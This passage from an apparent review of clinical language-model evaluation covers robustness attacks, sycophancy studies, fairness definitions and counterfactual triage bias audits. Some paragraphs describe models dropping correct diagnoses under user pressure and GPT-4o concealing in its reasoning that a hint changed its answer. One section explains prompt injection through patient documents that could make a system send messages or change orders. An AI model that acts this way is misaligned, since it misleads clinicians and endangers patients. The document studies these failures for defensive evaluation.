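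The altered instruction explains part of the result for some models and little of it for others. On its own, it lowered the median MedQA score from 86% to 80%. The scores of Llama-4-Scout, MedGemma and Gemma-3 fell by more than 35%, so these models had probably lost over a third of their correct answers before any of the six changes were made. But o3, o4-mini, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 stayed above 90% under the new instruction and still failed on 69% to 87% of their questions after the full search.

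Pan and colleagues do not report how often the models fail the robustness tests when a question is repeated unchanged. They did repeat the whole attack three times on three models, and the MedQA failure rates varied little between runs. The rates were 77.3% for o3, 90.3% for Qwen3 and 99.7% for MedGemma, with standard deviations of 2.5 points or less. They conclude that the failures are not sampling noise. However, a failure rate can be stable across runs even if some of the failures are noise. Measuring that noise would require asking each unchanged question as many times as the attacker gets to try.

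Rerunning the unchanged questions as a control would probably not change the MedQA results much. In Freyer and colleagues' repeat runs of that exam, even the least stable model changed fewer than 8% of its answers. Variation between runs could be much larger on HealthBench, because free-text replies vary more, the attacker picks a criterion that the model met once, and the best model's starting score was only 42%. A fresh reply to the unchanged message might miss the same criterion.

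Faulty test questions also add to the failure rate. Two physicians judged 96% of the inverted questions and 97% of those with impossible values to be valid, but only 86% of those with extra options. A search that stops at the first wrong answer will tend to stop on faulty questions, because medically correct answers to them are marked wrong.

Pan and colleagues accept that clinicians rarely ask inverted questions, but defend such changes as tests of capacity, because a model that understands why one drug is best should be able to identify which ones are not. That is a fair reason to include them in a search for weaknesses, but the 94% figure combines them with changes that could happen on any shift. The paper also rates the misleading cues as highly plausible but is inconsistent about their effect. Its results section describes them as highly effective on both MedQA and HealthBench, while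 its discussion describes them as ineffective on MedQA.

Even with these deductions, models that looked nearly perfect on MedQA failed on most questions when a determined tester had five tries. This makes DAS a good way to find specific faults. A run on 100 questions costs about $8 to $12, so a hospital could repeat it after every model update.

### Bias: one-sentence cues and patient identity

The bias test is better protected against noise. Fifteen models answered 415 multiple-choice questions on triage, diagnosis, risk and treatment five times each, and the most common answer became the reference. An attacking model then altered the case, and the tested model answered five more times. Pan and colleagues recorded a bias event if the most common answer changed. Adding one sentence, such as an appeal to a senior doctor's opinion or a mention of a recent bad outcome, changed 81% of the answers.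 Changes to the patient's identity, emotional tone or language each altered about 24%.

The 81% is a poor measure of fairness between groups of patients, because the added sentence describes someone's opinion or experience, not who the patient is. Some of the changes may even be reasonable, since the questions deliberately leave out detail, many have no single right answer, and a department head's view is some evidence, though weak, about an ambiguous case.

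The 24% identity figure is closer to a measure of fairness, but it is another worst case, not the share of patients whom these models would treat differently. The attacker used the model's first answer to choose, from 16 labels, the one it predicted would change that answer. Physicians had also picked most of the questions to expose unequal treatment. Some labels are medically relevant, since a homeless patient may need a different discharge plan.

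### Agreement with a mistaken user

*Sycophancy* is the usual name for a model's tendency to agree with a user at the expense of accuracy. To measure it, Ji, Guo and colleagues, in *MedOmni-45°*, took 1,804 multiple-choice questions and added hints that pointed to a particular option. There were seven kinds of hint, including a user's suggestion, a questionable source and a reminder of an earlier answer, each in two versions that favoured different options. For $N$ hinted prompts, let $b$ be the model's answer without a hint, $h$ the option that the hint favours and $a$ the answer with the hint. Then

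$$\text{sycophancy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum \mathbf{1}[a = h \text{ and } b \neq h]$$

This measure counts only switches to the hinted option, which excludes some of the random switching. Some remains because the models ran at temperature 0.5 with a single unhinted baseline.

The two closed models, GPT-4o and o4-mini, resisted hints better than the five open ones by about ten percentage points. But when a hint changed its answer, GPT-4o mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 20% to 30% of the time, compared with up to 84% for the open model QwQ-32B. A nurse who checked GPT-4o's reasoning would usually not learn that a hint had changed the answer. Ji and colleagues also report a universal trade-off between accuracy and safety, but their evidence is a correlation of –0.53 across seven models whose accuracy differs by less than five points. A correlation that strong would occur by chance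 about one time in five.

The source of a mistaken claim can strongly affect whether a model abandons a correct diagnosis. *ROUNDS* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models 1,035 cases piece by piece and asked for a diagnosis. It then presented the same wrong diagnosis as the view of either experienced clinicians or neighbours without medical training. The models abandoned a correct diagnosis in 2% to 6% of all cases when the view was attributed to neighbours, and in 6% to 40% when it was attributed to clinicians. The three worst models were among the four with medical training. In a more tightly controlled test of GPT-5-mini, only the description of the source differed, and final accuracy was 64.9% with clinicians and 71.8% with neighbours. The models could decline to answer, but they more often replaced a correct diagnosis with a wrong one than with an abstention.

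A model can reasonably give more weight to clinicians than to neighbours, since clinicians are usually better informed. Fang and colleagues also wrote prompts describing panels of five clinicians, some of whom backed the correct diagnosis. As the number of correct votes rose from one to four, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose from 62% to 90%. A model that never changed its answer would score perfectly on a test of misleading advice but gain nothing from a doctor's correction. A test therefore needs both right and wrong advice, in similar proportions to those seen at the hospital.

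*Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) found much lower rates when it tested five open-weight models on 500 consumer health questions. The models endorsed a false claim in 2.5% of cases when it came with the question, and in 7.0% when the user raised it after a correct answer. The second rate ranged from 0.4% for gpt-oss-120b to 14.1% for a distilled DeepSeek model, but gpt-oss-120b also graded every reply, including its own. The topic mattered even more than the model. Questions about risk factors and how common a disease is had a combined rate of 16.6%, against 1.8% to 5.5% for other topics, so how safe a model looks can depend on a benchmark's mix of questions.

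Newer models seem to hold on to plain facts well under pressure. *When Correct Beliefs Collapse* (2026) reports that two older models, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, increasingly dropped correct diagnoses as pressure built up over several turns. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) pushed eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, three times in a row. The models ended up endorsing the wrong answer in 1.3% of conversations about 62 plain facts, 12 of them clinical, and in 29.7% of conversations about logic puzzles where the user's answer took many steps to refute.

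Yang and colleagues then distinguished between models not knowing the answer and models abandoning an answer they knew, which a single sycophancy score combines. On the hard puzzles, models adopted the user's answer in 35.5% of conversations when they could not solve the puzzle, and in only 3.5% when they could. With reasoning at its maximum setting, the two models they retested stopped giving in on these puzzles. This suggests that a hospital should first check whether a model can solve a case unaided, because the two problems need different remedies. The study included no difficult diagnoses, on which models may behave more as they did on the puzzles than on the facts.

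In Yang and colleagues' tests, appeals to authority had no effect beyond that of plain repetition. This seems to conflict with *ROUNDS*, possibly because a clinician's expertise is relevant to a diagnosis but not to a logic puzzle. Fang and colleagues also used mostly smaller models and ran GPT-5-mini with minimal reasoning.

### False and hostile text in documents

A clinical system also reads text that nobody at the hospital has checked, such as referral letters, outside records, files that patients upload and web pages. Some of this text contains accidental errors. An allergy list may be out of date, or one doctor's guess may have been copied from note to note until it looks like an established diagnosis.

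Ping and colleagues provide indirect evidence on this, because some of their simulated users cited invented articles or guidelines. When the false claim came with the question, invented guidelines raised the rate of agreement from 2.0% to 3.1%. When the claim came after the model had answered, invented guidelines lowered the rate from 8.7% to 5.7%, perhaps because the model then examined the source more closely. The triage assistant receives the old records together with the new note, so the first result is more relevant. Putting a verified answer in the model's instructions reduced agreement from 3.7% to 1.3% for claims that came with the question, but only from 7.8% to 6.3% for later challenges.

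An attacker may write text to control the system, which security researchers call *prompt injection*. A language model receives the hospital's instructions and the patient's documents as one sequence of tokens, so it may treat a sentence in a document as an instruction. Training can teach it to put the hospital's instructions first, but does not guarantee that it will. The possible harm depends on what the system can do. An assistant that only writes summaries might leave out a finding, while one that can send messages or change orders could act on the attacker's instruction.

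A tester can run the same case with and without the hostile text on a copy of the system that holds no real patient data. The comparison should cover every action the system attempts and its written reply. Limiting the system's permissions and requiring staff approval for important actions reduce the harm even when the model follows the hostile text. None of the studies above planted hostile instructions in patient records, so their failure rates do not apply here. EKFZ for Digital Health's *Large Language Models in Medicine* announces a review in *Nature* that draws on cybersecurity as well as medical AI. The announcement warns that hospitals are adopting these models faster than anyone is building oversight.

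### Which pressures arise in ordinary care?

Wrong working diagnoses, irrelevant family history and mistyped vital signs all turn up in ordinary notes. Patients bring mistaken beliefs from the internet and, as *When helpfulness backfires* points out, may not know that a question rests on a false premise. They also press for treatment they do not need. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), simulated emergency patients pressed 19 models for unneeded treatment, and agreement rates ranged from 0% to 100% across the models. GPT-5-mini agreed in 47% of its encounters. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-3-mini agreed in none of their 75 encounters each, which is still compatible with a true rate of nearly 5%.

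Inverted exam questions and lists of nine options hardly ever come up on a ward. Deliberately hostile documents are probably rare too, but they are worth testing because an attacker can aim for the worst outcome and reuse whatever works.

For the ordinary pressures, a hospital can estimate the harm by multiplying how often a pressure occurs by how often the model fails under it. Suppose 2% of arrival notes contain a doctor's wrong diagnosis, and the assistant loses a correct answer in 15% of those cases, which is about GPT-5-mini's rate in *ROUNDS*. The assistant would then lose 3 correct answers per 1,000 notes. The hospital would have to replace the 2% with the rate in its own notes.

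## What does it mean for a clinical model to be fair?

Some of the changed answers that Pan and colleagues counted as bias may have made medical sense. Whether a change is unfair depends on the definition of fairness, and a system that meets one definition will often fail another.

### Four definitions

We can treat the triage assistant's output as a yes-or-no alert, raised for patients it places at level 1 or 2 but not for those at levels 3 to 5. Let $D=1$ if the assistant raises an alert, let $Y=1$ if the patient really is urgent, and let $G$ be the patient's group, either $a$ or $b$.

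The simplest definition is *equal decision rates*, which means that the system raises alerts for the same share of each group:

$$P(D=1 \mid G=a) = P(D=1 \mid G=b)$$

The formula doesn't account for who is sick, so a system could satisfy it by picking the sickest 20% of men and a random 20% of women.

*Equal error rates* take the patient's condition into account. Among urgent patients, the system misses the same share of each group, and among the rest it wrongly raises alerts for the same share:

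$$P(D=0 \mid Y=1, G=a) = P(D=0 \mid Y=1, G=b)$$
$$P(D=1 \mid Y=0, G=a) = P(D=1 \mid Y=0, G=b)$$

The correct answers often come from nurses' past decisions. If those nurses underrated women's symptoms, a model that copies them will look fair.

*Equal calibration* applies to systems that give a risk score. Of the patients with a predicted risk of 30%, the same share in each group turn out to be urgent, and the same holds for every other score $s$:

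$$P(Y=1 \mid S=s, G=a) = P(Y=1 \mid S=s, G=b)$$

The share of patients with a given score who are urgent can be the same in both groups and still not match the score, for instance if half the patients with a score of 30% are urgent in each group. For a system that only raises alerts, testers compare the groups' *positive predictive value*, the share of alerts that are right.

The last definition concerns single patients: both versions in a counterfactual pair should get the same answer. If $f(x,g)$ is the system's answer to a note with clinical details $x$ and group $g$, then

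$$f(x,a) = f(x,b)$$

and the flip rate is the share of pairs that break this rule. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) describes one way to build such pairs. The tester adds a single phrase to a fixed vignette, such as "Uninsured; no coverage for medical services", and leaves the symptoms, vital signs and expected tests alone. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, point out that this measures how the model reacts to the phrase. Real records also reveal a patient's background through names, postcodes and writing style, and a model could ignore the phrase but react to those.

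| Definition | What it protects | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Equal decision rates | Each group's share of a scarce resource | The system's outputs and each patient's group |
| Equal error rates | Sick patients, from a higher chance of being missed because of their group | A correct answer for every case, and enough urgent cases in each group |
| Equal calibration | Patients whose care depends on how staff read the score | Risk scores and later outcomes for many patients |
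| Unchanged answers | An individual, from different treatment because of a label | Notes that a tester can edit, and a clinician's view on whether the label matters medically |

### Why the definitions conflict

Suppose 1,000 older and 1,000 younger patients arrive, and 20% of the older group and 10% of the younger group are urgent. In each group, the system catches 80% of urgent cases and wrongly flags 10% of the rest, so its error rates are the same for both groups.

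| | Older patients | Younger patients |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 200 | 100 |
| Urgent and flagged | 160 | 80 |
| Not urgent but flagged | 80 | 90 |
| All alerts | 240 | 170 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 67% | 47% |

More than half of the alerts for younger patients are wrong, and nurses who notice this may start to ignore them. The decision rates also differ, at 24% and 17%.

Closing either gap would make the error rates unequal. For alerts to be right 67% of the time in the younger group, with the same 80 urgent patients caught, the system could wrongly flag only 40 people instead of 90, a false-alarm rate of 4.4% against 10% for older patients. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) states the general rule that two groups can have equal catch rates and equal predictive value only if their false-alarm rates differ. Equal decision rates would be worse here, because flagging 240 younger patients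 when only 100 are urgent would cause at least 140 false alarms.

No cleverer model would escape the conflict unless it made no mistakes. Let $p$ be the share of a group that is urgent, FNR the share of urgent patients missed, FPR the share of non-urgent patients wrongly flagged, and PPV the positive predictive value. Correct alerts make up $p(1-\text{FNR})$ of all patients and false ones $(1-p)\,\text{FPR}$. The ratio of false to correct alerts is also $(1-\text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$, by the definition of PPV. Setting the two ratios equal gives

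$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \cdot (1-\text{FNR})$$

If PPV and FNR are the same in both groups but $p$ differs, FPR must differ too. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) used this equation to settle part of a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. ProPublica had found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to get a high-risk label. The tool's maker replied that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups. Both were correct, which was possible because 51% of the Black defendants in the data reoffended, compared with 39% of the white defendants.

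A calibrated score can look fair by one measure and still miss many more cases in one group than in another. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example with two groups, in which 50% and 30% of people have the outcome. With a cut-off of 0.5 for both groups, positive predictions are right 73% and 69% of the time, which looks fair. But the score misses 28% of the cases in the first group and 53% in the second.

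A developer can also narrow the gap in error rates between groups by making a model less accurate. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) shows this with defendants' risk scores. False-positive rates became equal once the scores for Black defendants were barely better than random guesses, so who was detained depended largely on chance. A hospital should therefore ask for each group's error rates as well as the gap between them.

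The choice of definition depends on what staff do with the output. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests equal miss rates for a screening test that leads to a second look, and calibration for a score that a physician compares with a single threshold. The triage alert is closer to a screening test, since a nurse checks it and a missed heart attack is worse than a needless alert. Equal miss rates should probably come first. Chouldechova's equation shows the trade-off, but whether it is acceptable is an ethical question.

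### When a different answer is correct

Sometimes the right answer depends on the patient's age or ancestry. A new headache with jaw pain in a 75-year-old suggests giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries that can cause blindness and rarely occurs before 50. Chest pain and fever should make a doctor think of sickle cell disease sooner in a patient of West African ancestry than in one of Norwegian ancestry. A model that ignored age and ancestry would have a flip rate of zero, because changing them would never change its answer, but it would make worse diagnoses.

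In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) used 16,000 questions, many of them legal or social, to test whether models recognise when groups should be treated differently. They found that methods for reducing bias can backfire on these questions. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) offers the explanation that models can often detect the relevant difference but fall back on the simpler rule of treating everyone the same. Across ten models, results improved when the model had to identify which differences mattered before deciding.

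In the scoring guide from *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases* (Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues, 2024), raters first judge whether the ideal answers to the two versions of a question should differ, and then assess the model's two answers. Clinicians who prepare a fairness test can work in the same order.

Bellibatlu and colleagues also decide in advance which way an answer may change. For a patient who speaks little English, they accept an earlier follow-up appointment but not a later one, because allowing both would excuse the disparities that the test is meant to find. They allow no change based on insurance status when the model sets urgency or pain relief. These rules are the researchers' own judgements, and clinicians have not yet confirmed them.

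A model may also be right to consider a patient's sex when suggesting a diagnosis, but wrong to let it change how urgently it recommends care. Wong (2026), in *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, gave three models a case of lasting headache, blurred vision and morning nausea, symptoms that suggest raised pressure in the skull. One cause, idiopathic intracranial hypertension, is much more common in young women, so a model should give it more weight for them. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent 97% of 25-year-old men to the emergency room and only 7% of women the same age. Wong argues that both need urgent assessment because this condition can permanently damage eyesight. No clinician judged the case, so the standard for urgency rests on Wong's argument.

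It would be better to settle such questions before running any model. For each pair, at least two clinicians could separately record whether the diagnosis, the tests and the urgency must stay the same, may change or must change, and in which direction. If they disagree, the tester should leave the pair out of the main score and report how many pairs were excluded this way. A model fails a pair if the answer must change but the model gives the same answer both times.

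### Gender swaps on real emergency records

*EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, May 2026) applied counterfactual pairs to triage. The researchers drew 9,368 cases from the records of a Boston emergency department, spread across the five triage levels and eight kinds of complaint. They turned each case into a short note with the patient's age, gender, complaint, vital signs, history and medications. The records contain no names, so they added a first name typical of the patient's gender and race.

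They then wrote a second version with the other gender and a new name from the same racial group. "Keisha, 59-year-old female", who has abdominal pain and is breathing fast, became "DeShawn, 59-year-old male" with identical vital signs. They left 22 cases unpaired because the complaint, such as a prostate problem, was tied to one sex. This left 9,346 pairs.

Five models assigned a level to every note at temperature zero. Before the test, Young and Matthews had set a threshold of 5%: they would put a flip rate below that down to chance. All five models exceeded it. Every flip also has a direction, since one version of the patient gets the less urgent level. With flip rate $f$ and $r$ flips against women for each flip against men, the net tilt against women, as a share of all pairs, is

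$$f \cdot \frac{r-1}{r+1}$$

Young and Matthews report $f$ and $r$, and the last column of the table follows from them.

| Model | Flip rate | Flips against women per flip against men | Net tilt against women (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 1.11 | 0.5 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 1.34 | 1.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 2.15 | 4.4 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 0.92 | –0.5 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 0.92 | –1.8 |

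### Flips with and without a direction

DeepSeek and Mistral changed their answers about equally often, but DeepSeek's changes disadvantaged women roughly 770 times and men 360 times. If a hospital used DeepSeek, women would on average wait longer than men with the same notes. Mistral's changes were nearly balanced between the sexes, and its slight tilt against men is within the range of chance. An individual patient could still get the wrong level from Mistral, but neither sex would be systematically worse off.

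The ratio alone can mislead when the flip rate is high. Nemotron's tilt against men is about 170 pairs, roughly as large as Gemini's tilt against women (about 160 pairs). Yet Nemotron's ratio of 0.92 looks close to parity, and Young and Matthews describe its tilt as small relative to its many flips.

Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend an exact McNemar test to check whether flips favor one direction. If gender has no effect, each flip is equally likely to go either way. For chest pain, DeepSeek gave the less urgent level to the woman in 91 pairs and to the man in 10, a split that would almost never occur by chance. Gemini's ratio for chest pain was 4.83 to 1. The example of the woman with chest pressure whom the assistant puts at level 3 is therefore realistic.

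An average near parity can also hide disparities in opposite directions across groups. GPT-4.1-Nano's overall ratio was 1.11, but it was 0.80 for patients under 45 and 1.68 for those aged 65 or over. Gemini's ratio also rose with age, from 0.91 to 2.13. Young and Matthews note that this is the reverse of a known pattern in heart attack care, where the gap in death rates between women and men is widest among younger patients.

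When a model rates a woman's case as less urgent than an otherwise identical man's, the test shows unequal treatment but not which rating was wrong. The model may have rated the man's case too urgently. To tell which patient was harmed, we would need the correct rating for each case.

### Good calibration alongside a directional bias

Young and Matthews also checked calibration, using hospital admission, transfer or death as the outcome. For each triage level a model assigned, they compared the outcome rates for women and men. DeepSeek did as well as any model on this test. Among patients it assigned to level 2, 58% of women and 57% of men had the outcome, and at level 3, 43% of both did. Its largest gap at any level was 1.3 percentage points, well within the 3-point limit set in advance. DeepSeek also had the strongest bias against women of the models tested, yet an audit that checked only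 calibration would have passed it.

Calibration can miss errors on borderline patients because it describes the average patient at each level, and borderline patients hardly affect that average. Suppose 1,000 women belong at level 2, where 58% need admission, and 1,000 at level 3, where 43% do. The model wrongly moves 44 borderline women, half of whom need admission, from level 2 to level 3. The admission rate rises from 58.0% to 58.4% at level 2 and from 43.0% to 43.3% at level 3. Nobody would notice such a change, but the 44 women wait longer.

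Admission also depends on doctors' decisions. If doctors admit women less readily than equally sick men, a model that underestimates how sick women are could look well calibrated because its errors match the doctors' errors.

### Hiding name, age and gender

In one version of the test, the researchers removed the line with the patient's name, age and gender and replaced "he" or "she" with "they". This seemed to help some models and harm others. Gemini's flip rate fell from 11.7% to 0.5%, DeepSeek's stayed the same and Nemotron's rose.

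| Model | Flip rate, full note | Flip rate, details hidden | Agreement with nurses, full note (weighted kappa) | Agreement, details hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 0.44 | 0.21 |

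But without that line, Keisha's note and DeShawn's are word for word the same. Any difference in the levels a model gives them is variation between repeat runs, so the "details hidden" column shows the floor for each model. The floor may be somewhat different for full notes, because they include the patient's age. Young and Matthews measured a floor directly only for Gemini, which changed 2 of 499 answers. That check used a different hosting service from the one in the main test.

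Read this way, the results no longer show that all five models react to gender more than chance would explain. The 5% threshold was too low for DeepSeek, Mistral and Nemotron. Mistral shows no sign of a gender effect. Gemini clearly reacts to the changed name and gender, and GPT-4.1-Nano probably does.

DeepSeek's flip rate is no higher than its noise, but more than twice as many of its flips went against women as against men. Noise alone should affect both sexes equally, and the ratio was exactly 1.00 when the details were hidden. The flip rate can miss such a bias because, as Bellibatlu and colleagues show for yes-or-no decisions, a shift of $\delta$ in the chance of an alert raises the expected flip rate above the noise by only $\delta^2$. A shift of 4.4 points in every case would add about 0.2 points, too little to detect.

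Hiding the details therefore guarantees equal treatment within each pair, whatever the model, but it can reduce agreement with the nurses' levels. Agreement barely fell for Gemini but fell by more than half for Nemotron. Age is relevant to triage, so some of that loss was to be expected.

The researchers also tried removing only the name and gender, which gave DeepSeek a ratio of 1.25. This ratio compares the stripped notes with the originals, which did show gender, so it is doubtful evidence for the researchers' claim that age carries part of the bias. Two stripped notes with the same age are identical, so a model cannot treat them differently because of gender. Changing only the gender word and keeping the name gave DeepSeek a ratio of 1.57, so the word itself does seem to matter.

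### Fairness instructions and step-by-step prompts

Telling the models to ignore demographics had mixed results. Gemini's ratio fell from 1.34 to 1.10 with no loss of agreement, while DeepSeek's hardly changed. GPT-4.1-Nano's flip rate rose to 38.1%. Some of that rise may be noise, but its flips, which had been close to even, now went against men by a net 4.2 points. A hospital that added this instruction without testing it could have created a bias.

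Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered agreement with the nurses for all five models and raised the flip rate for four, to between 47% and 64%. Noise may again explain much of the rise in flips, but it cannot explain DeepSeek's bias against women, which nearly doubled to 8.6 points. The ratio fell from 2.15 to 1.35 over the same change, so a reader who saw only the ratio would wrongly conclude that the bias had shrunk.

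Gemini put 93% of patients at level 1 under this prompt, and its agreement with the nurses dropped to almost nothing. Young and Matthews think that listing risk factors one by one led models to rate patients as more urgent. These results could also come from how the software extracted the level from long replies, which were limited to 1,024 tokens. Step-by-step prompting worked well for Benning and colleagues, so the harm seems to depend on the steps and the model.

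### How far the EQUITRIAGE results reach

The cases come from one academic hospital and date from 2011 to 2019. The notes leave out things a triage nurse would see, such as whether the patient can walk or looks pale. Young and Matthews say that they tested level assignment from text, not triage itself. The sample contains nearly three times the real share of level 1 patients, so the flip rates do not predict how many of a hospital's patients would be affected.

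Another weakness is that each swap changed both the invented name and the gender. The researchers tried to separate the two effects for Gemini, but they ran those tests on a different hosting service. Flip rates were 18% to 19% whether they changed only the gender, changed only the name or removed both, compared with 11.7% for the full swap. The similarity of those three rates suggests that the change of service caused most of the flips in these tests.

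The test excluded only 22 sex-linked cases, which was probably too few. It kept cases of young women with abdominal pain, who can rightly get a more urgent level than men. Those differences would count as bias against men and could make a model's bias against women look smaller than it is. Clinicians would have caught these cases if they had marked the pairs beforehand.

In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, a later audit of pain treatment, Young and Matthews (2026) measured the noise floor, compared versions with the same random seed and used more than one name per group. They found almost no differences between groups. The task and most of the models were different, so this does not overturn DeepSeek's result on chest pain.

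## Do clinical language models treat some patients worse than others?

Young and Matthews found that DeepSeek was biased against women, but they used only one hospital's records and one kind of swap. Other researchers have tested many more groups of patients, and their results seem to conflict. Labels such as "Black" or "unhoused" have mostly led models to recommend more urgent care. The clearest harm so far has been to sick patients whose notes mention frequent emergency visits or a psychiatric history.

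### The same case with 32 backgrounds

The best-known study, by Mahmud Omar and colleagues, appeared in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. The researchers gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million answers, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*. Half of the cases were real and half synthetic (AIM Research, *Not All Patients Are Equal in the Eyes of AI*). UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* reports that the models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental-health evaluation for patients labelled Black, unhoused or LGBTQIA+, and CT or MRI scans for patients labelled high-income.

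An earlier, smaller version of the study shows more clearly how large the shifts were. *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024) used 500 invented cases and 23 labels. Across all nine models, labels such as "Black", "unhoused" and "transgender woman" raised the urgency score by 0.015 to 0.018. The models could answer only "urgent" or "non-urgent", so this means fewer than two extra "urgent" ratings per 100 patients. The effect on mental-health assessments was far larger. GPT-4o's score for recommending one was 73% higher for patients with the "unhoused" label than for the same patients with no label.

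Only two of the nine models showed a significant shift in urgency, and those results are weak. Testing 23 labels on nine models required 207 comparisons, so as many as ten could have passed the usual threshold for significance by chance. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the published study's patterns survived a correction for multiple comparisons, which makes that study stronger on this point.

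Newer models have not obviously improved. *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on GPT-5 with 500 cases and 32 labels. GPT-5's answers varied with patients' backgrounds as much as GPT-4o's did, and seemed worse on several measures. Prompting can help somewhat. UCSF reports that it reduced the bias in 67% of GPT-4o's cases.

### Race swaps on real records

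*Disparity Laundering* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) took 120 real emergency cases and changed only the race label. Five open models assigned triage levels, and the level differed between the Black and White versions in 6.2% to 10.6% of readings. When the levels differed, the Black version usually got the more urgent one. Llama gave the Black version the more urgent level 99 times and the White version 11 times, while Phi-4, the most even model, split 63 to 26. The net tilt towards more urgent levels for Black patients was 2.6 to 7.0 percentage points, depending on the model.

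The models ran at temperature 0.7, so some of these flips are noise, but noise alone would not favour one race so consistently. The 1,440 readings per model come from repeated runs of the same 120 cases, so they are weaker evidence than readings from 1,440 separate cases would be.

The models tended to choose less urgent triage levels than the hospital's nurses had, so rating patients labelled Black as more urgent brought four of the five models slightly closer to the nurses' choices. The difference in average error was tiny, at most 0.034 of a triage level. If any patients were worse off, it was those labelled White, who were slightly more likely to wait too long.

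An unnecessary mental-health assessment is more clearly harmful, because it takes time and may lead staff to blame a physical symptom on the patient's state of mind.

### Which patient got worse?

Label swaps alone cannot show which of two differing answers was right, so Philip Jarrett and colleagues (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2026) used real patients' outcomes. UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026) describes the design. Using emergency records from Stanford and from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, the researchers paired patients who had looked about equally sick on arrival. They asked three open-source models which patient in each pair was more likely to deteriorate and should come first. Given only neutral clinical information, all three models picked the right patient well above chance.

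The researchers then added a detail and counted how often the model switched away from the patient who later got worse. *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) reports 221,556 comparisons across 18 kinds of detail. Describing the patient as a heavy user of the emergency department caused harmful switches in every model and at both hospitals, in up to 9.4% of comparisons. A psychiatric history did so in up to 9.5%. Race, language and insurance status caused no consistent harm.

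Suppose the 58-year-old man with chest pressure has been to the department 17 times this year, and the assistant ranks him below a patient with a similar heart rate and pain score. A vignette study would show only that the answer changed. If the tester also knows that he had a heart attack two hours later and the other patient went home, the tester can tell that the ranking was a mistake and which patient it harmed.

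Outcomes are also an imperfect measure of risk, because they depend on the care patients received. A patient whom staff treated immediately may never have deteriorated, and would then count as the lower-risk patient in the pair.

### Why the results disagree

| Study | Cases | What changed | Standard of comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | 1,000 emergency cases | 32 backgrounds | The other versions of the same case | More urgent care and mental-health evaluation for several marginalised groups |
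| Wang and colleagues | 120 real cases | Race label | The same case with another race | 6% to 11% of levels changed, mostly towards more urgent care for Black patients |
| UT Southwestern | Pairs of real patients | 18 kinds of detail | Which patient deteriorated | Harm from frequent visits and psychiatric history, no consistent harm from race |

The third result may not contradict the first two. According to Alexander, the researchers added each detail to the summary of the patient who later got worse. This design can detect harm only from details that lower a patient's priority, because a detail that raises it pushes the model towards the right answer. If "Black" makes a model slightly more likely to prioritise a patient, as it did in Wang and colleagues' test, this design would find no harm from race. The harm would appear if the label were added to the healthier patient's summary, because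 the model might then rank that patient above the sicker one.

The same feature complicates the finding on frequent visitors. If they deteriorate less often than other patients with the same vital signs, a good model should take some account of that. Doing so would improve its predictions on average, but it would still count as an error in every pair where the frequent visitor was the one who got worse. To find out whether the models overreact, a tester would need to compare predicted risk with actual outcomes for all frequent visitors, including those who went home well. Even an adjustment that is justified on average doesn't help the frequent visitor who is sick. Missing an emergency is the worst mistake in triage, so 9% is worrying whether or not the models overreact.

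Results also depend on the clinical question and the study, so a single "bias score" for a model would average over these differences. In the 2024 version of the Omar study, the label "unhoused" barely changed urgency but had a large effect on mental-health assessments. Studies of pain relief disagree. The newsletter AI-Rx summarises a test of ten models on 1,000 pain cases, in which the models recommended more or stronger opioids for patients labelled Black, unhoused or LGBTQIA+ while also rating them as more likely to become addicted. Young and Matthews' pain audit found almost no differences between groups.

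### Stigmatising words in the notes

Doctors and nurses sometimes write about patients in ways that express doubt or blame. One note might read "still has 10/10 pain" and another "is insisting that his pain is 'still a 10'", though both record the same pain score. *Detecting stigmatizing language with large language models* points out that such terms can be copied from one note to the next. The record given to a model may therefore repeat one writer's opinion many times.

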